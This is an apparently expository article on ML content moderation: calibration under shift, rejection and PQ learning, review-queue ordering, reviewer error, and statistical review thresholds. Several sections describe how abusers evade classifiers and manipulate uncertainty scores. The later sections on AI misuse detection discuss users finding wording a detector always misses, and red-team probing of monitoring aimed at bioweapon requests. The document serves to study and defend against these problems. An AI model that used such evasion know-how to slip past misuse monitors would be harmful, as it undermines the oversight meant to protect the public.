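None of the usual fixes was enough. Temperature scaling on clean images barely changed the calibration error under severity 3 cloud, which was 0.403 instead of 0.400 for the satellite and aerial encoders. Ensembles helped somewhat at severity 3 but made calibration worse at severity 5 for one encoder. Their members were only simple classifiers on top of a shared encoder, so they all used the same misleading features. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

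The corruptions were artificial, and nobody has repeated the experiment with comments. But the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under severity 3 cloud (Kendall rank correlation 0.07), so a platform that picks the best-calibrated classifier on familiar comments should retest it on shifted ones.

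## Rejecting inputs when people adapt to the classifier

Natural shifts in the data happen regardless of what the classifier gets wrong. If a gardening forum opens a football section, for example, the new errors may have any uncertainty score. But people who want their abusive comments to stay up adapt to what the platform removes, which moves errors towards low uncertainty.

People can evade both the classifier and human review without knowing anything about the uncertainty score, because they can see which comments stay up and copy them. Suppose 1,000 people each post one abusive comment a day. On the first day, the classifier removes 800, moderators find 120 in the review queue, and 80 stay up because the classifier labeled them harmless with high confidence. The next day, half of the people copy wordings that stayed up. All 500 copies stay up, because the classifier labels them harmless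 with the same confidence. The other 500 comments are caught at the same rate as before, so 40 of them stay up too. The platform now misses 540 abusive comments instead of 80, and moderators find 60 instead of 120.

An attacker who does understand the score may push uncertainty in either direction, hiding errors from reviewers or flooding them with correct decisions.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites an investigation by Yuan and colleagues of explicit images that spammers use for advertising and phishing. To evade detection, the spammers changed the images conspicuously, whereas most research on attacks assumes changes too small to notice.

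### Abstaining near the decision boundary

One defence sends an item to a person whenever its adversarial radius, the size of the smallest change that would flip the decision, is below a fixed threshold.

Suppose an author can change an item by at most 8 units, and the system abstains within 2 units of the boundary. An abusive item that starts 6 units inside the "remove" region can end up at most 2 units beyond the boundary, so it still goes to a person. An item that starts 5 units inside can end up 3 units beyond the boundary, and the system leaves it up. A wider band sends more altered abusive items to people, but also more unaltered items that the classifier would have gotten right.

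In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) decided in advance what share of correctly classified, unaltered images their system would reject, then chose the band to match. The share was about 1% for handwritten digits (MNIST) and about 5% for house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. On the example platform, rejecting 5% of correct decisions would mean 4,800 unnecessary reviews a day, more than twice what the moderators can handle. Even 1% would take up nearly half of their time.

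The 5% also gave only a narrow band, which on CIFAR-10 was 18% as wide as the largest change the attacker could make. Checking whether an image lies in the band also takes ten forward and ten backward passes, plus two forward passes to compare the labels.

### Charging more for rejecting slight changes

A system can be unusable even if it does well by a measure often used in earlier research, which counted the rejection of any altered input as a success with no drawbacks. Chen and colleagues describe CCAT, a training method that rejected only 1.8% of unaltered digits and withstood attacks on 75.5% of them. But for 99.3% of the digits, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel had changed by more than a twentieth of the attacker's limit. A moderation system like this might need a person's help whenever someone made a typo.

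Stratified rejection charges more for rejecting an input that has changed only slightly. If k is the size of the change and B is the attacker's limit, one version of the charge is

rejection loss = (1 − k/B)^t,

where t controls how quickly the charge falls. With t = 2, rejecting an unaltered image costs 1, rejecting one changed by half the limit costs 0.25, and rejecting one changed by the full limit costs nothing. A wrong automatic decision always costs 1. The total robust loss takes the worst result an attacker can cause for each image and averages it over all images.

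The table uses a simpler penalty, which is 1 for changes up to 5% of the limit and 0 for larger changes. The last two columns compare rejection by low confidence with rejection by distance, using networks with the same adversarial training. Lower values are better.

| Images | Attacker's limit | CCAT | By confidence | By distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | as in training | 0.926 | 0.061 | 0.042 |
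| MNIST | larger | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.133 |
| SVHN | as in training | 1.000 | 0.472 | 0.380 |
| SVHN | larger | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | as in training | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| CIFAR-10 | larger | 1.000 | 0.849 | 0.781 |

Rejecting by distance was better every time, but attackers could still do a lot of damage. On CIFAR-10, they could cause a penalized result for about 43% of images, and for 78% with changes larger than the training had prepared for. On MNIST with the gradual charge at t = 2, distance did worse than confidence, with a loss of 0.130 compared with 0.075. Distance tended to reject heavily altered digits, and the gradual charge still penalizes most of those rejections.

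These results cover only images. To use stratified rejection on comments, a platform would first need a way to measure the size of an edit, which is hard because changing one word can reverse a comment's meaning.

### Robust classifiers and secure uncertainty estimates

In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues report that adversarial training, which is meant to protect a classifier's labels, also seems to make its uncertainty score harder to manipulate. For each image, they estimated the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce by changing the image within a set limit, then averaged the gap across images.

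They tested 23 robust classifiers, 15 on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. The average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. An attacker could therefore still move the score by roughly 15% to 40% of its full range. These figures leave out one CIFAR-10 network with a smaller gap, which they mark as unreliable because their attack may not work on it.

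Those figures don't include ordinary classifiers for comparison. The one direct comparison used two networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The average gap was 0.25 for the robust network and 2.64 for the ordinary one, out of a possible 3.04. The networks also had different designs, so adversarial training may not explain all of the difference.

Ledda and colleagues support the finding with a theoretical argument for two labels. Suppose the true probability of a label is z, and an attacker can shift the network's output by β. The best output for a robust classifier is then

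z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.90 and β = 0.10, this gives 0.82. Robust classifiers therefore tend to be underconfident, and Ledda and colleagues argue that an attacker must raise their confidence by more to make them look certain.

If β is the same for every comment, though, the formula shrinks each probability's distance from one half by the same factor, 1 − 2β, so this underconfidence doesn't change the review order. The narrower gap is useful because it limits how far an attacker can move an item up or down the queue.

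Robust training did not always keep the score useful under attack. Ledda and colleagues took six of the CIFAR-10 classifiers and disguised images from classes absent from the training data. The AUROC for separating these images from familiar ones fell from 0.836 to 0.674 for one network and from 0.840 to 0.348, worse than chance, for another. The researchers did not test text or measure whether entropy still ranked the classifiers' errors ahead of their correct decisions, as a review queue requires.

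### PQ learning

Neither distance nor entropy helps much against copying, because both score each item separately. If the system accepts a wrong decision on one item, it also accepts that decision on every exact copy. But a thousand near-identical comments may look suspicious as a group, even if each one looks normal.

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, uses this. The learner gets labelled items from the training distribution, P, and unlabelled items from the distribution of the new data, Q. The unlabelled items can come from anywhere, including an adversary. The learner returns a classifier and a rule for which items to reject.

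For example, suppose a platform removes comments as spam if they contain six or more links, because harmless comments in its training data have at most two links and spam has at least six. Spammers notice and start posting comments with four links. In the next batch of 1,000 comments, 300 have between three and five links.

A cut-off of three fits the training data equally well but gives those 300 comments the opposite label. Nobody can tell from the training data which cut-off is right, so the system rejects all 300. Each of the other 700 comments gets the same label from every cut-off that fits the training data, so all 700 decisions are right if the correct rule is a cut-off on links.

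Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, does this for any class of classifiers:

1. Fit a classifier, h, to the labelled training data.
2. Search the same class for a classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on as many new items as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the new items, reject every item on which they disagree. Repeat the search on what remains.
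4. Otherwise stop, and let h decide the remaining items.

The proof assumes that the correct rule belongs to the class. The correct rule agrees with h on the training data, so the search in step 2 can always choose it. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining new items, the correct rule would disagree with h on those errors, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few items of the old kind, because h and the alternatives agree on every training example.

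#### The guarantee and the complexity of the class

With n labelled and n unlabelled items, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the following hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of items from P.
- At most a share 2ε* of items from Q are both accepted and wrong.

Here

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is. It is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs on links, d is 1, because no cut-off can remove a comment with two links and leave up one with six. For linear classifiers on BERT's 768 features, d is 769. The table shows the formula's guarantees for δ = 0.05.

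| Class | n | Old items rejected, at most | New items accepted and wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off on links | 100,000 | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| Linear, 768 features | 100,000 | 87% | no limit |
| Linear, 768 features | 100 million | 3.4% | 6.9% |

These are worst-case limits, and real results could be far better. But Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some classes, no method can improve on the √(d/n) rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the limit therefore takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much without a shift.

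The guarantee does not limit the share of new items that go to people. That share can be as large as ε* plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is the smallest share of the old data one would have to replace to get the new mix. In the spam example, the system rejected 30% of the batch, but the example platform can review only 2%.

Disputed labels weaken the guarantee further. If the best classifier in the class is wrong on a share η of both old and new items, no method can ensure that the rejection rate on old items and the error rate on new ones both stay below √(η/8). With η = 0.04, that bound is 7.1%. PQ learning also assumes that correct labels stay the same, so its guarantee does not apply when a platform bans a phrase it used to allow.

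#### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters and built two test sets. Half of each set was ordinary letters. The rest was capital letters in the first set and thousands of near-copies of a few letters that a classifier had misread in the second.

SelectiveNet, a network that learns during training when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.8% on the set with capitals and 77% on the set with near-copies. The 77% probably refers to the near-copies alone, since half of that set was ordinary letters, which SelectiveNet almost never misread. The simplest version of the PQ approach trained a second classifier to tell training letters from new ones and rejected letters that were clearly new. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on both sets and rejected few ordinary letters.

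### When PQ learning is too slow or rejects too much

Rejectron's guarantee requires step 2 to find the best alternative classifier, and this can be computationally intractable even for simple classes. The letter experiment used ordinary training methods, which are fast but do not provide the guarantee.

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) requires less of the learner and lets it reject the whole new dataset. If the learner accepts, its classifier must have an error rate of at most ε on the new data. The learner must accept with high probability when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

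Their main test computes the average of each feature, and of products of several features, on the new data. If any average is too far from its value on the training distribution, the learner rejects everything. For linear classifiers and decision trees, this is much faster than known PQ methods, provided the training features follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. For some other classes of classifiers, any such learner needs time that grows exponentially with the number of features.

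A platform could treat a rejected dataset as a warning, but the rejection would not identify which comments moderators should read. The warnings might also be constant. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, object that the existing tests could reject a whole dataset over a shift much smaller than the error rate the learner was allowed. Their version tolerates shifts of about that size.

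They also give faster PQ algorithms for convenient training distributions, by removing regions where almost all the data are outliers. These algorithms are still slow for linear classifiers with noisy labels, where the running time is roughly the number of features raised to the power 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, that exponent is about 10,000, ignoring constants.

Assumptions about the training data are necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without them, testable learning is as hard as PQ learning. They show how to turn any learner that rejects whole datasets into one that rejects individual items. The method splits the data into regions, runs the learner in each one, keeps the regions where the learner accepts, and rejects those that contain almost nothing but new data. An efficient method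 for testable learning would therefore also solve PQ learning, which is already known to be hard for linear classifiers.

The same work shows that PQ learning becomes efficient for linear classifiers on any data if the learner can get labels for examples it chooses before receiving the new data. For moderation, people would have to label comments constructed for the learner, and a chosen point in a language model's feature space may not correspond to any comment.

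*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of decisions, such as driving. The system imitates an expert and stops at the first step where a selected alternative policy that also fits the training demonstrations would act differently. A moderation system might similarly pass a long conversation to a person at the first turn where classifiers that fit the training data disagree, but the paper's results concern imitation.

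None of these works tested PQ learning or testable learning on text moderation. The simple version from the letter experiment would be easiest to try, because it needs no measure of distance between comments. A platform would train a second classifier to tell its training comments from this week's, and send reviewers the comments that are clearly new. This should pick out the 500 copied comments if their wording is rare in the training data, but it would also send reviewers much of the harmless football section.

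## Ordering the queue when labels are disputed or misuse is rare

Every score so far has tried to put the classifier's likely errors at the front of the review queue. A platform may want its reviewers to do something else, such as find the most harmful items, settle the cases people argue about, or prevent the most expensive mistakes. Each aim needs its own order:

- **Chance of harm:** the probability that the item breaks the rules.
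- **Chance of error:** the probability that the automatic decision is wrong.
- **Human disagreement:** how evenly people would split over the label.
- **Expected cost:** the chance of error multiplied by what that error would cost.

Suppose the correct label for a comment is whatever most of a large panel would choose. The classifier removes comments that score above 0.50. A missed toxic comment costs $20, and a wrongful removal costs $2. Three comments arrive. The first is a sarcastic remark that a narrow majority of the panel would call toxic. The second uses new slang that wasn't in the classifier's training data, but nearly all of the panel would agree on its label. The third may be a veiled threat.

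| Comment | Probability of "toxic" | Automatic decision | Chance of error | Panel members in the minority | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.90 | remove | 0.10 | 40% | $0.20 |
| Slang | 0.60 | remove | 0.40 | 5% | $0.80 |
| Possible threat | 0.20 | leave up | 0.20 | 25% | $4.00 |

Each aim puts the three comments in a different order:

| Order by | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
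| Harm | sarcasm | slang | threat |
| Error | slang | threat | sarcasm |
| Disagreement | sarcasm | threat | slang |
| Cost | threat | slang | sarcasm |

Ordering by expected cost, the general form of Chow's rule, saves the most money if reviewers are always right. At these prices, the platform should also lower its removal cut-off. Leaving a comment up has an expected cost of 20p and removing it 2(1 − p), so removal is cheaper whenever p is above 0.09. The expected cost of the cheaper action is highest at that point, so the queue should start with comments near 0.09 instead of 0.50.

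Ordering by harm makes most sense when the system removes nothing by itself. Every automatic decision is then "leave up", so the chance of error equals the chance of harm, and ordering by either gives the same queue. Tonneau and colleagues simulated a harm queue of this kind. Only 0.29% of the tweets in their sample were hateful, and no classifier could find most of them without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Those averages imply that roughly one tweet in 22 there was hateful. That is far too few for automatic removal, but about 16 times the rate among all tweets.

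### Disputed comments and costly decisions

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tests whether one confidence score can both find disputed comments and reduce costs. It uses 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a dataset that records what share of raters called each comment toxic. The classifier is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav calls it System One and does not name the vendor.

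The model answered ten yes/no questions about each comment in a single call, at a cost of $0.000025. One asked whether the comment was toxic, and six asked about particular kinds of toxicity, such as threats and insults. The other three asked about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. Yadav calculated two scores from the answers:

- **Native confidence** uses only the first answer, p. The uncertainty is 1 − |2p − 1|, which with two labels gives the same queue as MSP.
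- **Spread** is the average entropy of the six answers about kinds of toxicity. It is high when several of them are close to 0.5.

The table shows how well each score found the quarter of comments that raters disagreed about most, and the area under a curve of cost against coverage.

| Order | AUROC for disputed comments | Area under the cost curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Native confidence | 0.46 | 0.504 |
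| Spread | 0.75 | 0.542 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.417 |

Native confidence was slightly worse than chance at finding disputed comments, and spread was much better. Spread was barely better than chance at reducing cost, while native confidence achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

The costs explain why a disputed comment may not be worth reviewing. Yadav set the cost of a missed toxic comment at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5, and treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as its probability of being toxic. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has the same expected cost as reviewing it, 0.5. If one rater in six called it toxic, removing it and keeping it each have an expected cost of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. Reviews reduce the expected cost only when between 10% and 50% of raters called the comment toxic.

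Native confidence did well on cost partly by accident. System One's toxicity probabilities are much too high. When it gives a comment a probability of 0.50, only about 24% of raters call the comment toxic. The comments it is least sure about are therefore close to the cost cut-off of one in six. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, ordering by closeness to 0.50 scored 0.554, which was worse than random. Ordering by expected cost scored 0.505, and Yadav recommends it to any platform with calibrated probabilities.

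Overconfidence may also explain much of the 0.46. On ordinary traffic, when the model gives a probability of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average call the comment toxic. The comments with the most confident predictions may therefore be among the most disputed. Correcting the probabilities might reveal this without any extra questions, but Yadav reports only how the corrected score affected cost.

Native confidence led to lower costs than spread in 12 of the 15 cost settings Yadav tried, including every one in which a missed toxic comment cost at least three times as much as a wrongful removal. Five of the 15 settings are unrealistic, though, because a review costs as much as a wrongful removal, so removing a doubtful comment would always be cheaper than reviewing it.

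The advantage of spread depended on the questions and the sample. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets gave an AUROC of only 0.52, and every set of three questions about kinds of toxicity did better. Yadav had also deliberately included extra disputed comments. On a subset of 435 comments, the AUROC was 0.61 for spread and 0.56 for native confidence. On a hate-speech dataset from another platform, spread's AUROC was 0.52. For Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, spread did worse than native confidence, at 0.68 against 0.75, although Perspective had been trained on Civil Comments.

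Yadav also compared System One with 14 frontier models at detecting toxicity, but on only 56 comments. System One had an AUROC of 0.83, and the others ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Only the best model was significantly better than System One, and the confidence interval for the difference in AUROC ran from 0.002 to 0.161. A test with so few comments could easily miss a real difference, and Yadav says the result does not show that the models are equally good.

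### When reviewers make mistakes

Ordering by error or by cost assumes that every review ends with the right answer. Let m be the chance that a reviewer gets an item wrong. A review then costs c_rev plus an expected m × c_mis for the reviewer's mistake, so it is cheaper than the automatic decision only when

e > m + c_rev / c_mis.

If a review costs $0.20 and an error costs $4, a decision is worth sending to a perfect reviewer when the classifier's chance of being wrong is above 5%. If the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, that threshold rises to 25%.

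In the example platform's original queue of 2,000 comments, moderators who are wrong 20% of the time would correct 640 of the 800 errors but overturn 240 correct decisions, halving the benefit of review. After the shift, they would correct 320 errors and introduce 320, leaving the total number of errors unchanged.

Reviewers may also make more mistakes on the items that an uncertainty score selects, because some comments are hard for everyone. Two experiments outside moderation had different results:

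- Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and human raters check 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Perfect raters would have raised it to 93.5%.
- Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used a wider range of questions, including advanced science and spotting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%. Sending all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

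A platform can find out which case it is in by having reviewers label a sample of queued comments whose correct labels it has already established more carefully.

Moderators often overrule automated decisions and sometimes each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions were part of disputes, in which different moderators made conflicting decisions. They describe this as one case in seven, but each dispute involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million items can have been disputed. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. When two people disagreed, the second had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. The study treats the last decision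 as correct, so it cannot show how often that decision was wrong.

#### Tired reviewers

Reviewers' accuracy can also change during a work shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading breast scans. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% later in the morning.

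Mou and colleagues built a system that sends an item to a person only if that person is currently more likely than the classifier to be right. It estimates this from the reviewer's position in the sequence and recent record. The system was right 92.1% of the time on hateful and offensive tweets, compared with 90.7% for a system that did not account for time, in a test with a simulated reviewer whose accuracy declined steadily. The simulated reviewer was equally accurate on easy and hard tweets, which is unlikely for a real one. The system also learns about a reviewer only from the items it sends them, so if it stops sending items, it cannot detect that the reviewer has recovered.

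*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models how workload changes reviewers' accuracy. In the simulation, each item sent to a reviewer adds to their workload, and their accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls. A platform that reviews a larger fraction of items without hiring more reviewers may therefore get worse decisions on the items it was already reviewing.

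#### Reviewers who follow the classifier

People can't correct an error if they accept the classifier's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared GPT-4's labels for a set of quotes with labels chosen by groups of annotators. When the annotators worked without help, only 40% of their labels overlapped with GPT-4's. The overlap was much higher when they saw GPT-4's suggestions first.

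This also lowers the measured review efficiency. If the example platform's moderators accept half of the 800 wrong decisions in the queue, they correct only 400. The platform records a review efficiency of 0.20 instead of 0.40, and the classifier looks more accurate than it is.

Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on the AI when they could see its explanation, confidence and label. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence avoided this and raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. The benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and by then the kinds of help that steered them more towards an answer did harm.

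Advice can also reduce some biases while strengthening others. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge disputes between customers and businesses. Participants tended to favour the business, for example when it made certain kinds of claim or threat. Suggestions labelled as coming from an AI weakened most of these biases but strengthened a few. The researchers had prepared the suggestions from real moderators' judgments, so the experiment tested how people respond to the label, not the quality of an AI's advice.

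### Why most misuse flags are false

Misuse of AI systems is much rarer than toxicity. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 involve serious misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else:

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are right, even though the detector classifies 99.9% of conversations correctly. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000 for half of the flags to be right.

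Small reviewer error rates also matter more when misuse is rare. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of the false flags, 100 innocent people could lose their accounts, compared with at most 90 who misused the system. A second reviewer who independently made the same mistake 1% of the time would reduce the 100 to one. But the same misleading details could fool both reviewers, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

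Many tests of misuse detectors are too small to measure such low false alarm rates. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports tests of commercial detectors and general-purpose language models in early 2025. Some of the commercial detectors caught none of the plainly worded harmful questions in certain categories, and the general-purpose models did better. But the test set had only 330 ordinary harmless prompts. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false alarm rate of up to about 0.9%, or about 90,000 false flags in 10 million conversations. One participant in the discussion of the work argues that detectors should be judged by the share of very harmful requests they catch at a very low false alarm rate on real traffic.

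### Why uncertainty is the wrong order for misuse

As with comments, ranking by uncertainty instead of by the probability of misuse puts the clearest cases of misuse at the back of the queue. A conversation with a 0.99 probability of misuse ties with one at 0.01, and both rank behind every conversation with a probability in between. If there are 20,000 of those and the staff can read 10,000, nobody reads the conversation at 0.99.

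That may not matter for a comment, because the system has already removed it. With misuse, the system may only refuse one request, and a person still has to decide whether to ban the user or contact the police. The provider therefore needs people to see cases that the detector has labelled correctly. Ranking by the probability of misuse, weighted by how serious it would be, puts those cases first.

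Neither order finds misuse that the detector gives a very low probability. Random checks are also a poor way to find it. In the example, the detector misses ten conversations out of 10 million, so reading 10,000 at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding one of them.

### Reviewing accounts instead of conversations

A series of conversations can be suspicious even if none of them is suspicious alone. Suppose an account has 20 conversations, each with a 5% chance of being misuse. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one is misuse, but a queue of single conversations ranks each at 5%. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found that the stronger of two language models they tested detected misuse better from a user's history (AUROC 0.86) than from single prompts (0.71).

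The chances are often not independent, though. If the user teaches computer security, that could explain all 20 conversations, and the chance of misuse for the whole account might be little more than 5%. A reviewer who can see the account's history is more likely to notice this.

Simply counting flags would also be unfair to heavy users. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone with 1,000 harmless conversations has a 63% chance of at least one false flag. An account score should adjust for how much a person uses the system. It works only if the provider can tell which conversations belong to the same person.

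### Whether a weak detector can be enough

Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* argues that, with account-level review, detectors don't have to be very good. It considers people who want an AI system's help to build a biological weapon, and assumes that they would need many requests and that the provider has checked their identity. In this scenario, experts read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and one confirmed case is enough to ban the user and alert the authorities.

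Suppose each harmful request has only a 5% chance of reaching the experts, and the user needs 100 of them. The chance that at least one reaches the experts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994.

Reviewer error has little effect on this result. If the experts recognise only 80% of the harmful requests they read, the chance of catching the user is still 98.3%.

The calculation depends much more on whether the 5% applies independently to every request. Suppose half of the people attempting this have found a way of asking that the detector always misses, and each request from the other half has a 10% chance of reaching the experts. The average is still 5% per request, but the provider catches only about half of these people. A detector that is hard to evade is therefore still valuable, and it also lets experts catch the same share of misuse while reading fewer requests.

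Redwood Research proposes several different detectors because wording that gets past one may not get past the others. Bans also limit how often a person can try. Redwood Research recommends that test teams with expertise in both biology and language models try to get about 50 varied requests past the system. It acknowledges that a few very good answers might be enough to do harm. If a user needs only ten requests, and each has a 5% chance of being caught, the chance of catching that user falls to 40%.

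Reviewers also have to act before the user has finished. If a user can send all 100 requests in an afternoon and the experts take two days to read the first flag, the ban comes too late. Redwood Research suggests pausing accounts with many flagged requests until someone has read them. This would prevent some harm during the delay, but harmless users with several false flags would have to wait too.

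## Setting and checking the review threshold after a shift

A platform that sets a review threshold needs to know how many wrong decisions will go unreviewed. Suppose people label 1,000 comments drawn at random from those the classifier would decide alone, and find 33 wrong decisions. The measured error rate is 3.3%, but the true rate could easily be 4%.

The binomial bound turns such a count into a guarantee. If the classifier is wrong on k of m labelled decisions, the bound is the error rate b that solves

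Σ C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed from j = 0 to k.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. The left side is the chance of finding k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. For 33 errors in 1,000 and δ = 0.05, b is about 4.4%. A higher true rate would produce 33 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so the platform can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 4.4%.

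### Choosing among several thresholds

A platform usually tries several thresholds and keeps the one that sends the fewest comments to people. Each extra threshold raises the chance that a bad one looks good because of a lucky sample. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, this raises the bound for 33 errors from 4.4% to about 5%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a binary search to limit how many thresholds they test. The search loosens the threshold when the bound on the error rate is below the target and tightens it otherwise. With 5,000 labelled items it takes 13 steps, and the bound at each step is allowed a failure probability of δ/13, where δ is the total allowed for the search. On CIFAR-10 images, they report a guaranteed error rate below 1%, at 99.9% confidence, while the classifier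 decides 78% of the images.

The reported bound of 0.99% looks too low. The reported percentages imply 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, and the formula gives about 1.5% for those counts. Even for a single threshold chosen in advance, 0.99% would hold with only about 88% confidence. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%, so the classifier may still have met the target.

When labels are scarce, the correction greatly reduces the number of decisions the classifier can make alone. In the *ShiftGuard* experiment, Gogulapati tested 315 rules, which combined five scores, 21 thresholds for each score, and three sizes of labelled sample. The bounds had to hold for all 315 rules at once with 95% confidence. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the classifier could decide alone with a guaranteed error rate of at most 5%.

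| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Feature distance | no guarantee | no guarantee | 62.0% |
| MSP, entropy and distance combined | no guarantee | 67.7% | 80.6% |

Each rule gets a δ of 0.00016, so even a rule that makes no errors must accept 171 labelled images to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. It would need 59 if it were the only rule. With 250 labels, there must therefore be almost no errors among the two-thirds of images that a score ranks as most confident. Distance ranked errors less well than entropy did, so it failed to meet the guarantee.

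The correction also makes the guarantee conservative. With 1,000 labels, the actual error rate for entropy was 2.05%, far below the 5% target. The *ShiftGuard* experiment used unaltered images, so it did not test any shift, and Gogulapati trained the network only once.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, test thresholds from strictest to loosest and stop as soon as the upper bound on the error rate exceeds the target. Each test can use the full δ, rather than a share of it, because the order is fixed in advance and the search never continues past a failure. The strictest threshold must still accept enough items. If it accepts only 40, the search ends at the first test, because even zero errors in 40 items cannot guarantee an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

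Their system asks language models which of two texts is better. For a target disagreement rate r, it guarantees that

P(model agrees with the human majority, given that it decides) ≥ 1 − r

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled sample. The models form a cascade, and the system sets each one's threshold using only the labelled cases that earlier models passed on. With three models, each gets δ/3, so the chance that any of them misses the target is at most δ. The disagreement rate of the whole system is an average of the models' rates, so it meets the target whenever all three do.

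Jung and colleagues measure confidence by prompting a model several times with examples of different annotators' choices and averaging its probabilities. The next table shows results for summaries of online posts, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement. The last column gives the share of 1,000 random splits of the data in which the system met the target.

| How the system sets the threshold | Coverage | Met the target |
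|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, accept at a confidence of 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, loosest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The bound made the system far more reliable at almost the same coverage as the second method. With δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires success in about 90% of splits.

Jung and colleagues also set thresholds using answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others. The system still met its agreement target in at least 90% of splits, but at 90% agreement it decided only 32% of cases. The shift was mild because all the answers came from the same collection of user conversations. They did not test moderation, where a decision could agree with the majority and still be wrong if the majority misreads coded abuse.

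### A guarantee on the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, guarantee an average error instead. Let λ be a setting that sends more comments to people as it rises, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on labelled comment i. The method picks the smallest λ for which

[L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B] / (n + 1) ≤ r,

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra B stands in for the next comment, as if the system were certain to get it wrong.

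The proof requires that no comment's loss rises when λ increases. Selective risk does not meet this requirement. If 40 of 1,000 automatic decisions are wrong and a stricter setting sends 100 correct ones to people, selective risk rises from 4% to 4.4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly when losses can rise with λ. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable procedures, roughly those whose result changes little when one more labelled item is added.

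A simpler solution is to control generalised risk, the share of all comments that the classifier decides automatically and gets wrong. Sending more comments to people never raises this share. For a target of 3.5% and 1,000 labelled comments, the number of automatic errors plus one must be at most 35, so the platform can accept 34 errors. A binomial bound with 95% confidence would allow only 25.

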